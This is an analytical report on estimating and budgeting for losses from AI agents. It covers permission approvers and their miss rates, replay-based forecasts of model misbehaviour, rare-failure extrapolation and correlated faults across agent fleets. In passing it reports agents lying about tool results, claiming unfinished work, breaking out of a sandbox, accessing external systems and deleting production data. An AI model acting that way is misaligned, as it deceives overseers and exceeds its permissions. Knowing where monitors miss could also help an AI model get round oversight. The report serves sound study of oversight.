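In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of requests for permission. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Carelessness can be tested by inserting a harmful request and seeing whether anyone refuses it.

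In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated approver, an AI model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

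The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, gave the automated approver tasks that left the scope or risk of an action unclear, and the approver performed far worse.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for.

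| Reviewer | Sample | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated approver (Anthropic, March) | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| Automated approver (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Automated approver (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| Automated approver (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |
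| Paid testers (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 people, one command each | 86% |
| People approving every action (Yan) | 34 people, seven actions each | 40% |

With only 52 cases, the 17 per cent figure is consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 30 per cent. Yan's figure probably includes some deliberate choices, because 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

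Letting people write their own rules did not help. Another 35 of Yan's participants could set rules in advance that told the agent to go ahead with an action, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked to do, and blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions.

The automated approver could avoid some of its misses by blocking more harmless actions. A stricter version missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 real actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 0.4 per cent for the version Anthropic released. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the stricter version catches about one more of them and wrongly blocks about 810 more harmless ones. At 50 cents of delay per wrong block, that extra catch costs about $400, which would be worth spending to protect a production database but not a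 folder of temporary files.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This may explain the poor result on ambiguous tasks, and it suggests that clearer instructions would remove some errors without a better monitor.

A person who approves by habit adds very little protection to an automated approver. In Anthropic's test, the automated approver let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Using both would have cut the share of dangerous commands missed from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. A deployer that multiplies the two miss rates will therefore overestimate the protection it gets from using both.

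People intervene when a decision seems worth their attention. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. A deployer may therefore get more from one careful review of a plan than from dozens of permission prompts.

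Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Other users had approved commands whose effects they could not see, which is why *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, which would give a deployer some warning that reviewers are paying less attention.

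Automated review avoids reviewer fatigue, but Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. At a catch rate of 89 per cent, checking one of the hypothetical deployer's ordinary tasks saves about 23 cents before the cost of the check. If the agent and its monitor each used 50 cents of computing per task, checking every ordinary task would cost more than it saved.

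### Errors that nobody has removed yet

OpenAI's pause of its long-running model, described earlier, shows how quickly the amount of misbehaviour that oversight misses can change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the added safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour in replayed cases and missed only actions that OpenAI judged low in severity.

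This is good evidence that more oversight could remove some of the misbehaviour that remained earlier, but weak evidence of how much is left. OpenAI describes the cases only as "a small set". Even with no serious misses in 20 independent cases, the true rate of serious misses could still have been as high as 14 per cent. OpenAI also already knew about these cases, and it notes that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time.

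The severity ratings also call for some caution. One of the misses was a command that could have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. A loss record would show no loss from it, but a deployer estimating next year's losses should consider what would have happened if the command had worked.

Anthropic ran a better test of whether improvements carry over to new cases. It strengthened its automated approver against attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, then had Apollo try a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The approver caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

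New models and new uses can add errors while repairs remove old ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August to strengthen safeguards, because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during cybersecurity tests. The pause came a month after OpenAI published its account of the replay. A miss rate in a budget therefore needs a date and the name of the model it applies to.

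### Counting the change from human error

People make serious mistakes in the same kinds of work. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its production database while trying to fix a fault. Several of its backup methods were not working, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes. The incident closely resembles the one at PocketOS, but one case cannot show whether people or agents do this more often. The studies of reviewers don't show it either, because they measure how well people catch an agent's errors, not how often people make such errors themselves.

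A deployer can get a better comparison from its own incident reports for the year before it introduced agents. If staff errors in the same work cost $90,000 a year and the agents' errors cost $120,000, the agents have added $30,000 to expected losses. The deployer still has to budget for the full $120,000, but only the extra $30,000 counts against the agents when it decides whether to use them.

A comparison of error rates between agents and staff has to cover the same tasks. If agents take the routine work and leave staff the difficult cases, the staff's error rate will rise even if they are just as careful as before, and the agents will look better than they are. The budget also has to cover the total number of errors, which may rise if agents do far more work than the people they replaced. An agent that makes half as many errors per task but completes three times as many tasks will cause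 50 per cent more errors in total.

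## Whether an agent's failure rate can be predicted before deployment

A deployer can look up how often its staff made mistakes last year, but an agent that has not started work has no such record. Its error rate has to be estimated from tests, and the number of tests the deployer can run limits how rare a failure they can rule out.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its tasks. If tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record never proves that p is zero, but it makes high values of p implausible. Setting the chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

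(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tasks, the deployer can conclude that the failure rate is below about one in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean tasks, or about 4.7 million tasks if one fails.

The hypothetical deployer runs 20,000 tasks a month, so three million tasks would take twelve and a half years. Running many copies of the agent at once would be faster, but at the 50 cents of computing per task assumed earlier, the tests would cost $1.5 million, more than 12 times the deployer's expected annual loss.

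Engineers met this problem long before there were AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They calculated what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing:

chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

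The program has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. By the same formula, an agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without failure has a 50 per cent chance of completing another 10,000 without failure, but only a 9 per cent chance of completing another 100,000.

Other evidence is of limited help. If all ten of a developer's earlier products met a requirement, someone who knew nothing else should still estimate a one in 12 chance that the next will miss it. Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing will show whether it has.

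The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. If a system is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, ten copies tested continuously would run for more than 100,000 years, on average, before the first failure. Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and can process each one quickly in a test. A program that handled one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Few agents qualify, because a task that takes an agent an hour in use will usually take about an hour in a test.

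Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They denied having proposed a fixed limit, though these arguments are sometimes read that way. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the checker could recognise a failure. Both doubts apply to agents. If an automated grader catches only half of all failures, n tasks with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n.

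### Replaying past conversations with a new model

One way to make tests realistic is to reuse what people have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a message from the user.
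2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

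The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lies about what a tool had returned. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the final forecasts were blind, although the model was already in use by then.

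OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5 times and largest errors of roughly tenfold. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was even larger and concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
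|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, when they actually increased, and its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

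If a deployer's forecast of $120,000 in annual losses had errors of this size, the true figure would lie between $80,000 and $180,000 about half the time. An insurer could allow for that range by adding a margin. A 21-fold underestimate would mean losses of $2.5 million, and the insurer would not know beforehand which of its forecasts was that far off.

The simulation also failed to beat the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, mainly because of its predictions for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This pattern is of limited use because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

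OpenAI's usual safety tests were an easier baseline to beat. They consist of difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and the researchers converted the results into forecasts. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the actual rates in six of the nine categories where a comparison was possible. Across the three forecast releases, the simulation also predicted the direction of large changes correctly in 12 of 13 cases, against seven for the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues corrected two mistakes in their analysis after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, and the team no longer treats the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts as a confirmed result.

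Forecasts should improve for two reasons. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, and without those differences the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The team says it has since removed the difference it suspects most. Models also find it hard to tell a replayed conversation from a real one, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and nearly all traditional tests.

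Few deployers have millions of conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested forecasts based on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, but forecast errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. An agent deployer would do better to replay its own task logs, even if it has far fewer.

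### What the method has shown for agents

The accuracy figures above all come from chat. To replay an agent's session, the tester also needs something to respond to the agent's commands. A session can involve hundreds of commands, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

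Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used coding agents based on GPT-5.4. Another AI model simulated the result of each command. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

A separate model then compared real and simulated endings and tried to pick out the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information. This rose to 49.5 per cent with all of it, almost the same as guessing. When the researchers replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the original sessions.

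The simulation is therefore realistic, at least for sessions where OpenAI had kept the complete code. It is still unclear whether the simulation predicts what a new agent will do. Williams and colleagues give forecasts for GPT-5.5 but do not compare them with its behaviour after release. The 1.5-fold error found for chat may not carry over to agents.

The PocketOS case suggests another limit, which is that simulation may be better at predicting how often agents misbehave than how much damage they do. A replay that included all of the company's files would have contained the stray key, and might have shown that the agent would use it. But a model generating Railway's reply would have had no particular basis for showing that deleting the volume would also delete the backups.

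### Extrapolating from near failures

OpenAI says Deployment Simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Testers have to extrapolate to estimate the rates of rarer behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from how close a model comes to failing on prompts where it has not yet failed.

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so every prompt has some probability p of causing a failure, even if it is tiny. Jones and colleagues estimate p for each test prompt and convert it into a score:

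ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for the highest scores the logarithm of S tends to follow a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. A deployment of n prompts should contain about one prompt from the riskiest 1/n, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

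ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous prompt in the deployment. In the invented example below, the tester has measured 1,000 prompts, and the score rises by 0.69 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Chance that it causes a failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.77 | 0.00001% | Measured |
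| 1 in 1,000 | −2.08 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.39 | 1.8% | Extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.69 | 13.5% | Extrapolated |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But in a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the worst prompt would cause a failure about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that requested instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent of all forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a budget, since a forecast of 1 per cent would count as accurate if the true figure were 0.1 or 10 per cent.

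They also forecast how models would answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, but choosing an answer is very different from taking an action. Applying the method to an agent would be expensive, because estimating p can mean running the same long task hundreds of times.

### Why the forecast can be far too low

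Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets of prompts from the same source. They did not study what happens when real users send different kinds of prompts, and they warned that a test set might be too small to capture the extremes.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that this can be a serious problem even when the source is the same. They took real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and scored each by the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

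One explanation for forecasts that are too low is a rare kind of prompt that is far more dangerous than the rest. If it makes up one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The tester then extrapolates a straight line from the scores of ordinary prompts, but the worst failure in deployment comes from the rare kind. A better formula would not help if scores on common prompts contain no information about the rare ones. Forecasts can also be too low without any such prompts, if the risk among the highest scores rises faster than the straight line.

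For an agent, the rare kind of input might be a task in which it happens to open a file containing a key to the production database. Replaying ten thousand tasks without such a key would provide very little evidence of what the agent does when it finds one. A deployer that knows about this possibility can plant a fake key in its tests, which is a better use of money than running thousands more ordinary tasks.

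Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small group that stands in for testing and a large group that stands in for deployment. They use the small group to forecast failures in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

| Setting | Reduction in squared forecast error |
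|---|---|
| Language model told to keep a password secret | About 60-fold |
| Agent crossing a grid, where a few rare layouts contain traps | 14-fold |
| Password task, changing the model as little as possible | 4.4-fold |
| Toxic prompts, changing the model as little as possible | 3.2-fold |

Squaring the error makes these gains look larger than they are. On the toxic prompts, a 3.2-fold reduction in squared error would turn a forecast that was 100 times too low into one still about 13 times too low. On the grid, ordinary training for better performance improved the forecast just as much.

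Predictable failures can still be common. In one trial without the usual safeguards, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Schwarzer and Niekum normally prevent this by blocking changes that would raise a task's risk score. The largest model they trained this way had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's leading agents. Most deployers rent their models and cannot retrain them, so the technique is mainly of interest to model developers.

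### Failures that nobody thought to look for

A forecast covers only the kinds of failure that someone has told the grader to count. Calculator hacking was a new kind when it appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so the audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The researchers had designed it to detect any new type of failure that occurred in at least three of every 100,000 replies, assuming it would notice anything that appeared ten times in the sample.

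Some failures become apparent only when users react to them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then check whether the model was at fault. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet program that would delete selected data. The model wrote one that deleted entire rows, and the mistake was discovered only after the user ran it and complained of losing everything.

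When an agent works overnight, no user is present whose worsening mood could signal an error. The closest substitute is probably the corrections people make the next morning, such as restoring a backup or reversing a payment. A deployer could check each correction for a cause missing from its list of causes.

Tests are also weakest where an agent's abilities are new. For example, OpenAI's tests did not predict that its long-running model would break out of its sandbox. Replaying old tasks would also have missed this if none of them had lasted long enough for the behavior to appear.

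### Estimates that go out of date

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability in one setting does not show how reliable it will be in another. An agent's setting includes its instructions, tools, permissions and mix of tasks, any of which may change more often than the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. Some of the weekly variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during a release.

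The remedy depends on what has changed. After a model update, the deployer can replay old tasks, since they are still realistic. If the deployer adds a new kind of work, the old tasks are of little use and it has to collect new ones. Wider permissions give the agent more opportunities to do harm, so the deployer would have to replay old tasks with the new permissions in place, and should also reassess how much damage the worst action could do. Williams and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of accuracy after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

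Frequent updates also limit what a deployer can learn from real use. If the hypothetical deployer changes models every four months, each model completes 80,000 tasks. Even no failures in those tasks would show only that the model's failure rate is below about one in 27,000, and the deployer would have to start collecting evidence again with the next model.

### Which tolerances can be checked, and when

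Like the 1 per cent trial described earlier, a limited rollout, in which the agent does a small part of the real work under close watch, would seldom expose a rare failure. It is nevertheless often suggested as a way to catch whatever tests miss. An agent given a tenth of its work for six weeks would complete 3,000 tasks, enough to support a limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. A replay could cover ten times as many tasks for $15,000 plus the cost of simulating the tools. The rollout's advantage is that the customers, outside systems and new kinds of task are real.

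| Tolerance | Clean tasks needed | When the deployer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, reversible errors in familiar work, at most 1 in 100 | 300 | Before release |
| Ordinary loss events in familiar work, at most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Before release, if the replay is realistic and the grader reliable |
| Reversible errors that depend on customers, outside systems or new kinds of task, at most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | During a limited rollout |
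| Irreversible or ruinous actions, at most 1 in a million | 3 million | Neither before release nor during a rollout |

Deployers most want a guarantee against the harms in the bottom row. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such extreme reliability. They cited guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability required.

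A deployer can do the same with two modest tests. Suppose 30,000 replayed tasks show that the agent attempts a destructive deletion in fewer than one task in 10,000, and 300 test deletions, all recovered, show that recovery fails less than once in 100. If deletion attempts and recovery failures are independent, the agent will permanently destroy data in fewer than one task in a million. Showing this directly would take about 100 times as much testing.

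The weak point is the assumption of independence. Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay on deletions, and a test of the dashboard would have passed, but PocketOS's agent used the API, which had no delay. Butler and Finelli warned similarly about backup programs that engineers write separately in the hope that they will not fail together. In one of their examples, each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence could underestimate the rate of joint failure more than 300-fold.

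## Whether large losses arrive together

Independence matters for paying for losses as well as for testing safeguards. Budgeting for the average loss works when losses are numerous, small and unrelated, because low losses in some places offset high losses in others. It fails if one fault makes many agents go wrong at once, or if a single loss exceeds all the others combined.

### One fault, many agents

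Xu and colleagues treat a shared fault as a single event that either happens to everyone or to no one. They write about an insurer's customers, but the same arithmetic applies to a fleet of N agents. With probability q the fault occurs, and the mean loss per agent is μ₁. Otherwise it is μ₀. Apart from the fault, the agents' losses are independent. The variance of the average loss then has two parts:

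Var(average loss) = [(1 − q)σ₀² + qσ₁²]/N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Here σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of one agent's loss without and with the fault. The first part comes from independent chance variation in each agent's loss and shrinks towards zero as the fleet grows. The second part comes from the fault and does not contain N, so it stays the same however many agents there are.

Suppose the fault has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a year, and each agent loses $50,000 if it does and $500 if it does not. The mean loss is 0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $50,000, or $995 per agent. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $49,500, or about $4,925. If each agent instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of the same fault, the mean would still be $995, but the average loss per agent would vary much less in a large fleet.

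| Number of agents | Standard deviation of the average loss, separate faults | Standard deviation of the average loss, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,925 | $4,925 |
| 100 | $493 | $4,925 |
| 10,000 | $49 | $4,925 |

A cautious deployer with 1,000 agents might set aside twice its expected loss, or $1.99 million. If the agents share a fault, that would be more than enough in 99 years out of 100, but would cover only 4 per cent of a $50 million loss in the remaining year. Insurers have the same problem. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer holds less money per customer than the mean loss in a fault year, its chance of ruin cannot fall below q in the long run, however many customers it signs up.

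The pricing formula described earlier adds up the separate tail losses of an insurer's customers. In this example, that sum is exactly right when the agents share a fault, but about nine times too high when 10,000 agents have separate faults.

Few real faults would strike every agent. If a fault reaches only a tenth of the fleet, the standard deviation it causes also falls to a tenth, or about $490. The deployer therefore needs to estimate both how often shared faults occur and how far they spread. It can work out the spread from an inventory of which agents use which models and tools. The frequency is much harder to estimate. Running more agents provides almost no extra evidence about q, because a year with a million agents is still only one year in which the fault did or did not happen.

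### One loss larger than all the rest

Pooling can also fail when losses are independent. Suppose a deployer has 1,000 losses of $2,000 each and then one of $5 million. The last loss is two and a half times the total of the other thousand, and it raises the average from $2,000 to about $7,000.

With ordinary losses, the typical error in an average halves when the number of losses quadruples. The error shrinks more slowly when losses have heavy tails. If the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^a, with a between 1 and 2, the typical error in the average of n losses is proportional to n^(1/a − 1). For a = 1.25, one of the tail shapes considered earlier for bank-style models, halving the error takes 32 times as many losses. If a is 1 or less, the losses have no finite average and pooling does not help.

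Trout and colleagues warn that if losses have sufficiently heavy tails, an insurer that sells more policies adds exposure to catastrophe faster than premiums to pay for it. This applies only to the most extreme tails. When tails are less heavy, pooling still works, but the pool may have to be much larger than a new insurance market can provide.

### Signs that agents could fail together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to a market estimate that Trout and colleagues cite. Three cloud companies also provide roughly 60 per cent of the computing, storage and networking that agents depend on. These shares indicate how far a fault could spread, but not how often one will occur.

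They may also overstate the spread. Each provider sells several models that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps much less when a model keeps running but makes bad decisions than when it goes offline, because the deployer has to notice the bad decisions before it can switch.

One update can change a model's behaviour for many users. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users found that the model flattered them and could reinforce delusions. Agents have also failed together on a small scale, such as when four runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises attacked the same real company.

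The risk of a large simultaneous loss from agents is still inferred rather than observed. Trout and colleagues found demonstrations of attacks that could disrupt agents everywhere, but no major loss from such an attack. They also found no catastrophic loss from strange behaviour among groups of interacting agents.

There is weaker evidence that the worst incidents are growing. Trout and colleagues' examples begin with Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022. By 2025 they include wrongful death suits and a Minnesota solar company's claim that false statements in Google's AI search results cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. These are selected cases, and most concern statements by AI systems rather than actions by agents.

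The largest loss on record also tends to rise as incidents become more common, even if each incident is no more dangerous. With a tail exponent of a = 1.25, the 3.8-fold increase in Trout and colleagues' incident index would nearly triple the typical largest loss. The losses in their examples differ by much more than a factor of three, but nobody has shown that these were the largest losses of their years.

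At the four-month doubling rate mentioned earlier, the length of tasks that agents can complete alone grows eightfold in a year. An agent that works longer without a check can do more damage. But task length measures what an agent can finish, and a deployer can let its agents work longer without giving them access to more money or data.

### The CrowdStrike precedent

Ordinary software has already produced a loss of this kind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the cybersecurity company released a routine update to customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. One part of its software had checked the update using 21 input values, but another part expected only 20. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the attempt to read the 21st value went past the end of the data and crashed the computer. The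 company had no test for the condition that exposed the mismatch.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*). The disruption lasted for days. It also reached companies that did not use the software, because many of CrowdStrike's customers were suppliers that others depended on (S&P Global).

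Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated only the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss per company ranged by industry from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, published the estimate five days after the outage.

The losses from this one fault also had a heavy tail. Xu and colleagues list a disputed claim by Delta Air Lines that the outage cost it $500 million. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that Parametrix put the loss for all air travel companies in its study at $860 million. If both figures are right, Delta lost more than the other airlines combined.

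A faulty model update might do its damage more slowly than CrowdStrike's error, which customers noticed immediately because it crashed their computers. The update might raise the chance of a wrong payment from one in 10,000 to one in 500 while every agent still appeared to work. Fewer agents would fail in the first hour, but the fault could last for weeks, and withdrawing the update would not recover the money already lost.

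### Which remedies reduce the loss

The table applies four remedies to the 1,000 agents in the earlier example, assuming that each works as intended.

| Remedy | Average annual loss | Loss in a year with a fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $995,000 | $50 million | None |
| Divide the agents equally among four models with unrelated faults | $995,000 | Usually $12.9 million | Replaces one large loss with smaller, more frequent ones |
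| Cap each agent's annual losses at $10,000 | $595,000 | $10 million | Reduces the loss |
| Send each update to 1 per cent of agents first | About $505,000 | About $1 million | Reduces the loss |
| Insure losses above $5 million | $995,000 before insurance | $50 million, of which the insurer pays $45 million | Moves the loss |

With four different models, the deployer has a fault in about four years out of 100 instead of one, but each fault usually costs about a quarter as much, so the expected loss is the same. Diversification is still worthwhile for a company that could survive losing $13 million but not $50 million.

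However, the models' faults are probably at least partly related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

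Programs written by different models also share faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents built on models from several companies write the same missile-defence program, then ran 48 working versions on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

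Having three versions vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one exceptionally bad version accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and when a version fails alone, the other two outvote it. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among program versions achieved only 43 to 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When a single model wrote all the versions, the share was below 30 per cent. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program had to accept.

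All three studies measure wrong answers or faulty programs, so they cannot show how often different models would take the same harmful action. Still, their results make it a poor assumption for a budget that different models' errors are fully independent. Agents that run on different models may also share an access key, a set of instructions or a hosting company. Railway's API would have deleted PocketOS's data whichever model had sent the command.

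A spending or action cap enforced outside the model reduces losses by stopping the agent before the damage grows. It works against both heavy tails and shared faults, but a limit on each agent is not enough for a large fleet. A thousand agents with a $10,000 limit each can still lose $10 million together, so the deployer also needs a limit on the fleet's total. Trout and colleagues propose similar limits for the wider economy, using circuit breakers that would slow or isolate whole groups of agents when they behave abnormally.

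Payments are easy to cap in this way. The deployer can also limit how many records the fleet may delete in an hour, but one record may be worth far more than another. Spending limits don't help much when the harm is a leaked medical file. Caps also block some legitimate work, particularly on busy days.

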